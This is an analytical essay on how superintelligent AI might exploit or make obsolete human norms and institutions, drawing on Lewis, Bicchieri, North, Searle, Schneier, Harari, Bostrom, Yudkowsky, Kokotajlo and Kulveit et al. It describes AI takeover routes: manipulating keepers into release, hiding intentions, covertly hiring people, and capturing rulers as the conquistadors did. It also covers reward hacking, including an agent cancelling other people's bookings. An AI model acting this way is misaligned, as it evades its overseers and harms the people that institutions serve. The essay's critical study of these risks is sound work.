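# How superintelligent AI could exploit or outlast human social norms and institutions

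## What norms, institutions and social categories are, and what keeps them in force

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task, including social skills. People live by shared arrangements such as manners, contracts, courts, money and elections, and the titles and rights that go with them. These arrangements work because people expect one another to uphold them, and very few rest on physical force alone. People built them, mostly without a plan, for beings with human memory, speed and needs. An AI system that understood them better than the people in them might use them for its own ends or its users' ends. It might also do so much of what people now do for each other that the arrangements no longer served a purpose.

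How likely a superintelligent AI is to exploit or outlast a social rule depends on what keeps the rule in force. Philosophers and economists have given fairly exact answers, though they do not all agree.

### Conventions and social norms

The simplest case is a convention, a way of doing things that each person follows because the others do. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis started from coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. For example, drivers on a two-lane road care little whether traffic keeps left or right, but they care a great deal that they all do the same. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reduces this to a game in which two players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

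On Lewis's first definition, a regularity in behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His fuller version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds that some other regularity would have served instead, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Police enforcement plays little part in keeping a convention in force. American highway patrols punish people for driving on the left, but Lewis remarked that if he expected the other drivers to be on the left, he would drive there too, whether or not there were patrols.

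A convention sustains itself. People conform, others see this and expect them to keep conforming, and that expectation gives everyone a reason to conform again. This process depends on beliefs, but the beliefs need not be true. Lewis imagined two people who lose each other in the subway and both go to Charles Street, because the day before one had told the other a story about people who found each other there. It doesn't matter whether the story was true or whether either of them believed it.

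Many social rules require people to give something up, unlike the rule of driving on the right. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), reserves the term "social norm" for these rules. One example is the rule of dividing a cake equally. The person with the knife may want the larger slice, especially if nobody is looking. She will cut equal slices if she knows that the rule exists and applies here, and if she prefers to follow it because she expects enough other people to follow it and to think that she should. Some people also need to believe that others may reward or punish them. Without these expectations, she would no longer prefer to follow the rule, which distinguishes a social norm from plain benevolence.

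Bicchieri shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. In her version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who wants only the money defects whatever the other does. A norm follower instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting on a cooperator third, and being the only cooperator last. A norm follower therefore does best by making the same choice as the other player. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem like those Lewis described, but it remains a coordination problem only while each player expects enough of the others to comply.

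Critics of Lewis objected that his account of convention required too much conformity. Margaret Gilbert's counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still send. Bicchieri's account allows for such cases, because a norm exists if enough people would follow it under the right expectations, whether or not they follow it now. One of her examples is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. They avoided situations where the norm of reciprocity would apply, so they never had to break it. Conversely, a norm that most people privately dislike can survive because each of them assumes the others comply out of conviction. In both situations, people act on what they believe about others, whether or not those beliefs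 are accurate.

Norms also apply to types of situation, so whoever frames a situation can influence which norm people follow. Posters along the Italian coast ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. Bicchieri saw such cues as a possible tool for policymakers, who would need to predict how people will interpret a situation and which cues will stand out to them. A better model of society would improve those predictions.

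### Institutions and social categories

An institution is a lasting system of rules and roles. In *Institutions*, Douglass North (1991) defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These include formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal ones, such as taboos and customs. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), he also included the way people enforce these constraints.

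North argues that people need institutions because cooperation is easy in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record, but hard between strangers who meet once. Merchants who shipped goods abroad used to send a relative with the cargo. As trade grew, they came to depend on standard weights, notaries, consuls and courts. Someone who pays a distant shop in advance today relies on contract law and the card company's refund rules. North and John Wallis estimated that transaction costs made up 25 per cent of American gross national product in 1870 and 45 per cent in 1970. If machines could check every stranger's record and enforce every promise at almost no cost, many of these arrangements would no longer be needed.

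North argued in his Nobel lecture that those with the bargaining power to make formal rules make them to suit themselves. He added that organisations form around whatever the rules reward, so if the rules reward piracy, pirate organisations will form. He also built his theory on the limits of human knowledge. People act on incomplete information and on mental models that are often wrong, and experience often fails to correct them. A superintelligent participant would not share those limits, or not to the same degree.

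Institutions also sort people and things into classes. A social category, such as citizen or owner, exists because people recognise it and attach rights or duties to it. In *What Is an Institution?* (2007), John Searle wrote the underlying rule as "X counts as Y in C". For example, a certain line (X) counts as the goal line (Y) during a game of football (C) (Smit and Buekens, 2023). The painted line cannot physically stop a ball, but it functions as the goal line because the players collectively treat it as having that status. Searle contrasts such institutional facts with brute facts. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003) gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

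Whether people cooperate with a partner can depend on whether they categorise it as a human or a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. The experimenters told them, truly or falsely, which one they were playing. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot.

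These accounts partly conflict. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejected an attempt by Hindriks and Guala to merge his "counts as" rules with accounts of institutions as equilibria, that is, stable patterns in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Robert Sugden has objected to Lewis that respect for possession can persist as a convention even though each person would be happier if the others always gave way. Still, all of these accounts make a rule depend at least partly on what people expect or accept from one another. North's does so least exclusively, since he also gives weight to courts and coercion.

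### One game, two ways to fail

A small game like Lewis's shows how a rule of this kind can fail. A thousand people each choose between two practices, such as two marketplaces. Practice A is worth 4p to each follower, where p is the share of people who follow it, and practice B is worth 3(1 − p). A is the better choice when 4p > 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

| Share following A | A pays | B pays |
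|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 45% | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The situation is stable if everyone is on A or everyone is on B, because a person who switched alone would get almost nothing. Having everyone on A is better, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3.

Suppose that 450 people follow A. It is slightly ahead, and if nobody interferes, the group will drift towards A and a payoff of 4 each. But somebody who collects a fee from every trader at B can reverse the drift by paying 22 people to switch. With 428 followers left, following A yields 1.712 and following B yields 1.716, and each further departure makes the next one more attractive. A committed minority that stuck to B on principle could have the same effect without any payments. Knowing p more accurately than other people do is valuable here, because a rival who believed that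 A had 600 followers would have budgeted for paying 172 people and perhaps given up.

She could also change people's beliefs without first changing anyone's behaviour. Nobody in the group sees p directly, so they infer it from acquaintances or a published count. If she convinces them that the figure is 40 per cent, they expect 1.60 from A and 1.80 from B, so they switch to B. Their switching soon makes the false figure true, as happened with the story about Charles Street.

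Both manoeuvres are exploitation, because she gains from a rule in a way that follows its form but defeats its purpose. The people in the group still pick the practice that seems best given what the others do. They end up with 3 each, less her fee, when they could have had 4. The skill itself is neutral, since someone could also use it to move a group from B to A, which would leave every member better off by 1.

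Real groups would be harder to move than this one, because people differ in how many others they need to see following a rule before they follow it themselves. Also, a trader who feels that her friends expect her at A will not leave for a gain of 0.004.

If we add an option C that yields 5 whatever anyone else does, nobody who goes by these payoffs will keep to A, which yields only 4 even when all thousand people follow it. What they believe about p no longer matters. This requires no deceit or tampering. It is obsolescence, in which a rule may survive on paper and in people's speech but no longer serves the purpose that kept it in force. Lewis recorded a small real case. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes, and residents settled on the convention that the original caller would ring back. The convention still worked and nobody had attacked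 it, but after a decade or so the cut-offs ended and it was no longer needed.

Exploitation and obsolescence can also reinforce each other. If C yields 3.5 instead of 5, practice A can survive, but only while more than 87.5 per cent of the group follow it, where 43 per cent used to be enough. Starting from full compliance, A now collapses if one person in eight leaves, whereas before it took four in seven. If C yields 5 but is open to only half the group, and that half leaves, the people who remain get at most 2 from A instead of 4.

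### What it would mean to model society better than people do

The fee collector knew p. In a real society that sort of knowledge comes in at least three grades.

Predicting average judgments means saying how most people would rate an act, for example how rude they would find reading at the dinner table. Researchers have already tested large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) on this. Predicting individuals and experiments requires more, such as saying which 22 of the 450 traders would move and at what price, or how a group would behave in a trial nobody has run yet.

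Predicting how society will react to one's own interventions is harder still, and more computing power may not overcome the difficulty. Social predictions are reflexive, which means they change what they predict once people know of them or act on them. A published forecast that A will fall to 40 per cent can cause the fall. News that someone is paying traders to leave might instead rally the rest to stay. Whoever intervenes has to predict the response to the intervention, the response to being found out, and what other forecasters will do.

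Forecasters have plenty of survey data on average judgments and some evidence about individuals from past experiments, but no record of how a society responded to a move that nobody has made. An AI system could therefore surpass every human at predicting average judgments and still be poor at predicting the effects of its own actions. It would not need that foresight to defraud one person, but it probably would to capture a whole institution while people noticed and responded. Making an institution obsolete requires no social insight, since option C empties the marketplace even if its inventor understands nothing about the traders.

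No AI system of late 2026 is generally considered superintelligent, but experiments with existing systems provide evidence about mechanisms. They can show that people treat a partner differently once they know it is a machine, or that a model can guess what a community finds rude. If a present system can do something, a far more capable one presumably could too. A present system's failure is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail, unless the obstacle lies in the world, as when the necessary data do not exist. These experiments cannot show what a superintelligence would aim at, or how courts, firms and voters would respond to it over many years. Yasseri and colleagues are similarly cautious even about the machines people already live with, and separate established findings from longer-term consequences that scholars have only proposed.

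### Four views

People hold roughly four views about AI and institutions. The first is that AI could exploit social rules and shared beliefs, much as the fee collector does. The second is that institutions will lose their purpose once economies and governments no longer need people, which is option C on the scale of a society. The third is that institutions would bind AI systems as they bind other powerful actors, and would adapt as they have before. The fourth, the hopeful one, is that AI could help people build better institutions and get groups out of arrangements like B.

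People who hold these views disagree about how well AI systems can predict people and societies, whether prediction brings the power to change minds and norms, and whether AI can find gaps in written rules faster than lawmakers and courts close them. A further question is what happens to an institution when its assumptions about people stop holding, such as the assumption that a long letter took someone an evening to write. Another is how norms form and change among AI agents and the people who use them, once the agents also count towards p.

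## The view that AI could exploit social rules and shared beliefs

The fee collector in the marketplace game left the other traders worse off without breaking any rule. Several writers expect AI to do something similar to whole societies, but they see different weak points. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, is mainly concerned with written rules, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari with the stories and texts that lead people to accept rules at all. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, add that a machine might persuade, pay or deceive the people inside institutions.

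### Written rules as code

In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier argues that hacking need not involve a computer. He defines a hack as something that a system allows, that its designers neither intended nor foresaw, and that benefits the hacker at the expense of some other part of the system.

His main example is tax law. Like a computer program, a tax code turns an input (a year's finances) into an output (the tax owed), and it contains mistakes. The American tax act of 2017 accidentally classed death benefits for military families as earned income, and some families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. A loophole, which is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose, differs from that mistake because somebody can profit from it. Companies such as Google and Apple used one called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", moving profits through Irish and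 Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. This loophole came from the way the laws of three countries interacted, so no single country's law contained it.

At present people find loopholes slowly, because the search takes expertise, time, creativity and luck. Schneier expects AI to change the speed, scale and scope of the search. A search that takes months might take days or seconds. It might turn up thousands of loopholes instead of a few, and the same methods would work on environmental or food safety rules. In the magazine essay *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) doubted that the American tax authority could cope with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. Worries about reputation and punishment also restrain human hackers to some extent, but might not restrain an AI system.

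Someone could deliberately use an AI system to exploit social rules, for example by giving it the world's tax codes and asking for profitable strategies. An AI system could also exploit them by accident through reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. One programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier thinks accidental hacks of social systems are more dangerous than deliberate ones because people might never notice them. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

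Schneier thought in 2021 that vagueness would protect many systems from AI hacking for a while, because an AI system needed formal rules, a clear goal and feedback on its progress to search for hacks. He expected the first AI-generated hacks in finance, where the rules are close to calculations, and expected sports and legislatures to be safe for longer. Yet he also wrote that systems based on flexible norms are easier to hack than systems with rigid rules, because they leave more room for interpretation. The two claims are compatible if vague norms offer more openings but only a hacker who understands how people will interpret the norms can use them.

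Language models have become much better at handling vague text since 2021, so this protection has probably weakened. Raghavan and Schneier still argue that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. A system with that defect may find loopholes by accident, but it would be bad at judging which ones people will tolerate.

Schneier's long-run forecast is more hopeful. His essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find 271 flaws and then fixed them. Schneier expects developers to run such searches routinely before releasing software, which would eventually favour defenders over attackers. Legislators could likewise test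 a tax bill for loopholes before passing it.

The danger lies in the transition, because existing rules were never tested this way. A software company can patch a loophole within days, but a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists may block the change. Successive American administrations have failed to close the carried interest loophole, which has existed for decades. Officials can sometimes act faster. When taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 property taxes in 2017, before a new cap on deductions took effect, the tax authority ruled by the end of the year that most of them could not.

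The economist Robin Hanson is less hopeful about software. In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that attackers have the advantage over defenders because holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and exploit than to patch. He thinks the remedy is to rewrite software on more secure designs. Doing the same for a tax code would mean rewriting it from scratch, and anyone who benefits from the present code could object.

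Testing bills in advance also helps only if legislators want the loopholes closed. Schneier points out that lobbyists get loopholes written into tax law on purpose, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator's knowledge. An AI system that can check a bill for hidden loopholes could presumably also help a lobbyist hide one. Schneier's forecast therefore depends on politics at least as much as on how well AI finds loopholes, which researchers have begun to test.

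AI could also exploit people's beliefs about what others think. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, it received 22 million, and perhaps half of them used stolen identities. Schneier expects millions of text-writing bots to influence "what we think others think".

### Institutions made of words

Harari's 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* describes human rights, gods and money as things that people created by telling stories and writing laws. Most money is only digital information, and its value comes from what bankers, finance ministers and others tell people about it. All three are institutional facts in Searle's sense, and until now humans have written all the stories that sustain them. Harari argues that if AI systems become better storytellers than people, they will start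 to produce the laws and religions that people live by.

He also describes how an AI system could form what feels like a close friendship with someone and use it to change that person's opinions. People might come to rely on a single AI adviser for news and for decisions about what to buy. He considers arguing with a bot about politics a waste of time, because the bot has no opinions to change and can use the conversation to refine its message.

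Harari went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he predicted that AI will take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion (Digital Watch's session transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He gave Judaism as one example, saying that Jews gain religious authority only by learning the words in books. No human can remember all the words in all the Jewish books, he said, but an AI system easily could. He then asked what happens to such a religion when an AI system is the greatest expert on its holy book.

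Being the greatest expert on a text does not by itself give anyone authority over the people who live by it. A law professor may understand a statute better than any judge, but it is the judge's reading, even if mistaken, that binds the parties until a higher court reverses it. In a story in the Talmud, a group of rabbis disagree with Rabbi Eliezer about ritual purity, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. The majority overrule him anyway, on the ground that the law is "not in heaven". They could decide the matter because their community accepted their procedure. In Searle's terms, X counts as Y only if people accept that it does, and skill alone does not make them accept it.

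Institutions also rely on enforcement, as North stressed. To show that stories give money its value, Harari cites Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who were much better at telling stories than at creating anything of value. They did very well for years, but courts eventually convicted all three of fraud. Harari argued at Davos that force depends on words too, because nobody can build an army without convincing thousands of strangers to cooperate. He is right, so persuasion could in principle reach soldiers and police. But armies also depend on pay, habit, fear and a shared understanding of who is in command, so a newcomer more persuasive than the general would still be outside the chain of command.

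Harari's main question in the speech was whether countries should recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and bring lawsuits. Corporations, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India already have this status, but humans make decisions on their behalf, whereas AI systems could make their own. By asking the question, Harari accepts that people can refuse recognition, so being good with words is not enough to obtain it.

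He doubts that they could refuse for long. If the United States let AI systems run companies, other countries would have to admit those companies or cut themselves off from American finance. Recognition can also come about by default. He says that bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade, although hardly anyone decided that they should.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of Harari's claim. Humans could keep every office in a court or a church while AI systems wrote most of the judgments and sermons. The AI would then have much of the influence over a ruling, even though the judge who signed it still held the authority. This would require judges to trust the drafts and stop checking them closely. It would also depend on how well AI can change people's minds, which experimenters have begun to measure.

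### Social manipulation as a route to power

Schneier's argument doesn't require a superintelligence or assume that AI systems will have aims of their own. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) does require a superintelligence. He lists six kinds of task at which one might excel, including strategy, hacking, technology research and social manipulation. A system with great social skill could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade governments and companies to do what it wanted. These skills would matter most early on, while it was still weak and had to hide its intentions. Bostrom says it might gain power by taking over political processes or manipulating financial markets, but he suspects this would be slow compared with building its own advanced technology. If so, the system would use institutions for a while and later discard them.

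Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI system without a body would at first need people to do physical work for it. It could pay them with money it earned or stole online, and many of them would never learn who their employer was. The book describes such a takeover in detail but presents it as only one of many possible paths. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against a top chess program, where people can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

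The comparison assumes that being smarter is as decisive in society as in chess. A chess program knows the full position, and the rules never change. An AI system trying to take over a government would have incomplete information about the people involved, who could change the rules once they realised what was happening. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome both problems, but the chess program's record isn't evidence that it would.

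### The shared argument

These writers share an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Laws, markets, money and public offices work only while enough people accept them and expect others to do so. (A theoretical claim about what institutions are.)
2. They all contain weak points, either loopholes in their wording or mistaken beliefs about what other people think and do. (Empirical.)
3. A superintelligent AI would find these weak points, and predict how people would react to its use of them, better than the people who protect the institutions. (Empirical.)
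4. The AI or somebody who controls it would want to exploit them. (Empirical.)
5. It would have the means to do so, such as money, access to computer systems and people willing to act for it or recognise its claims. (Empirical.)
6. It would gain more than people could win back by noticing and responding. (Empirical.)

It follows that a superintelligent AI could take wealth or power from the people whom institutions serve, largely by using the institutions' own rules.

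Schneier supports the claim about weak points with Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are always either incomplete or inconsistent, and he believes this holds more generally. But Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems that can express arithmetic. It does not show that a tax code contains anything a taxpayer could exploit, so the long record of real loopholes is better evidence for the claim.

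The claim about motives is easy to accept for human users. Schneier is confident that the big investment banks are already secretly using AI to search tax codes, although he offers no evidence. It is more controversial whether AI systems would have such motives themselves. Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, but his argument is about systems with strong long-term goals, and researchers disagree about whether training will produce such systems.

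The last two premises are the hardest to test because no AI system has tried to take over a society. Some writers have looked for evidence in history instead.

### Small groups that took over large societies

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts about AI, wrote an essay on three such cases for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and conquered the Aztec empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spanish went on to take over the Inca empire, which was even larger. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

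Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the conquests, and that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy. Cortés asked for an audience with the Aztec emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him. Pizarro reached the Inca emperor by promising peace, gifts and useful information, then ambushed him and gave orders through him. Neither man had to build a new system of government at first, because people kept obeying the captured emperors.

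This looks like the kind of exploitation Schneier and Bostrom have in mind, but the conquerors did not start out understanding the society better than its own members did. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. Kokotajlo's explanation is that the Spanish and Portuguese had experience of conquest overseas, while the people they attacked had never faced anything like it. Records of their cunning also call for some caution because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, the Spaniards' own accounts recast the conquest as a just war.

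Control through a captured ruler did not last either, and the Spaniards needed an army once people stopped recognising his orders. By the summer of 1520 the people of the Aztec capital were rebelling against Cortés's men, even though he still held the emperor, and the Spaniards lost heavily as they fought their way out. In Peru, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements.

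For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. It would be almost as accurate to say that the Tlaxcalans and other peoples overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help, and that the Spaniards then betrayed their allies. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the case more relevant to AI. He imagines a conflict between two groups of humans in which one group has AI advisers, and the advisers become the real rulers of the winning side. But he attributes only part of the Spaniards' success over their allies to cunning, and he doesn't fully explain the rest.

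Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had made considerable progress before smallpox became a problem, that it killed his allies as well, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of the capital's strength, Cortés would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one.

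That calculation assumes that a society losing nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its strength. It may keep far less, because an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can leave the survivors unable to organise a defence. In case disease did matter a great deal, Kokotajlo offered in his replies the narrower conclusion that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a much larger society during a period of chaos. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

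The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by people from the same small region, at about the same time, cannot be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But he found the third case by looking for another story like the first two, so his search favored successes. There were also failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have returned. Afonso failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. One reader also asked why small groups don't take over countries more often today, and suggested that international law or a leading power might punish the attempt. The three conquests show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, partly by using that society's rulers and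 rivalries, but without a count of the failures they cannot show how often this would succeed.

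## The view that institutions would lose their purpose once people are no longer needed

On the second view, people could lose control of their institutions without anyone outwitting them, whereas Cortés had to capture an emperor and the fee collector had to know how many traders were at each market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people mainly because they cannot run without them, and that AI could gradually end this dependence. The process resembles option C in the marketplace game, where traders left practice A for something better. In this case, employers, governments and audiences would stop relying on other people because AI served them better.

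### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument begins with the claim that large social systems broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. People also steer them without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought and so have to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence has more effect than the deliberate kind. People rarely notice it because every society so far has had it.

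In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). About 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. So people do most of the buying, and most of them can buy because they are paid to work. A customer in a rich city can get a coffee whenever she likes because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about her.

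Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow Charles Tilly, a historian of European states, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. A ruler who wanted a motivated army and a skilled workforce had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Cultures also depend on people, because beliefs and customs spread only if somebody adopts them. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it ruins its followers it tends to disappear with them, which has limited the damage.

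One objection is that these systems never served people well. Markets have traded in human beings, and governments have starved and murdered their own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this. They claim only that there has been a limit to how badly institutions could serve people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They do not claim that present institutions are just or that they satisfy everybody.

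Even that floor was very low for some people. The plantation economy of the American South depended on enslaved workers for generations and did little more for them than keep them alive to work. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied their peasants to the land. Being needed protected people only when they could also refuse to provide what others needed. This weakens the argument as a description of the past but makes the threat from AI more precise. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers who can refuse have some power over employers or governments, and they lose it if machines can replace them.

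### What happens when AI can do the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or washing clothes. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment too, and eventually nearly all the mental work that people do. Most people would then lose their wages, and with them the unintended influence their spending has on what companies make. Their deliberate influence would also weaken, because strikes would lose their force and a company with a bad reputation could fill its jobs with AI systems.

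The history of the labour share is awkward for this forecast but can't settle it, because no past machine could do everything. The share held near 60 per cent while electricity, cars and computers changed almost every job, and an optimist could conclude that machines create about as much work as they destroy. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those machines always left something for people to do. They also sketch a model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before the last tasks are automated, so rising wages would be little reassurance if the model is right.

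Companies would still need customers, but the customers would not have to be people. One automated company could build data centres for another that designed its chips, and GDP would count both transactions. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer than they are today through shares, welfare payments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Housing and food might then become unaffordable, even as entertainment became almost free.

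People who own shares in AI companies could live on the profits after losing their wages, and many people already own some through their pensions. But a share is an institutional fact in Searle's sense, and it has value only while courts and governments uphold the owner's claim. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, so the example fits the milder outcome better than the harsher one.

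This can happen without any AI system deceiving anybody or wanting power, through decisions that can each be sensible for the person who makes them. A manager who lets an AI system choose suppliers may just be trying to keep up with a competitor. Human staff need years of training, and employing them brings payroll taxes and safety rules, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Young people may also stop learning a trade they expect machines to take over, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

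AI systems could also get better at the harmful things that markets already reward. Social media companies have used constant testing to make their products more addictive, and a more capable system could search for human weaknesses much faster. If AI systems wrote, passed on and selected most of what people read, a destructive ideology might no longer need many human believers to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. This is evidence that such a pattern can pass from one model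 to another through human culture. But people did most of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behavior, so the case is weak evidence that people could not stop a worse pattern.

### Governments that live on AI profits

If AI systems did most of the work, governments would collect most of their revenue from its profits. They would have less reason to educate citizens or keep them healthy enough to earn, and they would lose less by taking away civil liberties. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, countries whose governments depend largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the support of the army and the rich.

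Norway is the best-known exception. It had an elected parliament and competing parties for generations before it found its first large oil field in 1969. The state pays its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and a budget rule limits how much of the fund the government can normally spend each year. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Several Gulf monarchies had autocratic rulers before they had oil, so oil cannot fully explain how they are governed now. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy in general.

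The Norwegian case suggests that rich democracies could tax AI companies heavily without losing control of their governments, if they had strong institutions before the money arrived. But it doesn't test the harder part of the argument, because no country has yet had both a rich government and a population it could do without. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay high taxes on their earnings, and their government could not run the hospitals or the army without them. Even the Gulf monarchies rely on soldiers, police and millions of foreign workers.

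Pensioners may be a closer comparison. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers and have children who care about them. A group can therefore do well for decades after employers stop needing it. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to retire, and soldiers and officials have elderly parents. A whole population of dependants would have no such allies unless the owners of AI systems felt an obligation to them. Their votes would still matter, at least until a government found that it could ignore elections or gave the vote to AI systems that can be copied.

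### Whether one system can correct another

Voters might use the state to protect their incomes, or public opinion might turn against companies that replaced all their workers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such corrections would be enough, because economies, states and cultures can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public attitudes.

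They also argue that fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for nearly everything while it depended on them for very little. A government that shielded people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they could read and say. Giving voters more direct power might not help if AI systems had already shaped their beliefs.

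The tobacco case also supports the opposite conclusion. Scientists, courts and legislators eventually exposed the companies' conduct, and smoking fell sharply in many countries. That took decades, during which millions of people died, but the people who fought the companies kept their votes and jobs throughout. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that failures could spread between systems, but they do not show that the failures would spread faster than people could correct them. Most of their disagreement with more hopeful writers is about which would happen faster.

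In the last step of the argument, people become unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly lead to human extinction, which is a much larger claim than the argument's other claims. A government that had no need of its citizens might neglect them or support them cheaply, depending on who controlled it and how scarce land and energy had become.

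Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, or how complex new laws have become. Legislators could require human oversight, tax AI revenue and restrict what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs a company, the more it gains by evading it, and a country that restricts AI may lose ground to one that does not.

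### Soldiers and officials who refuse

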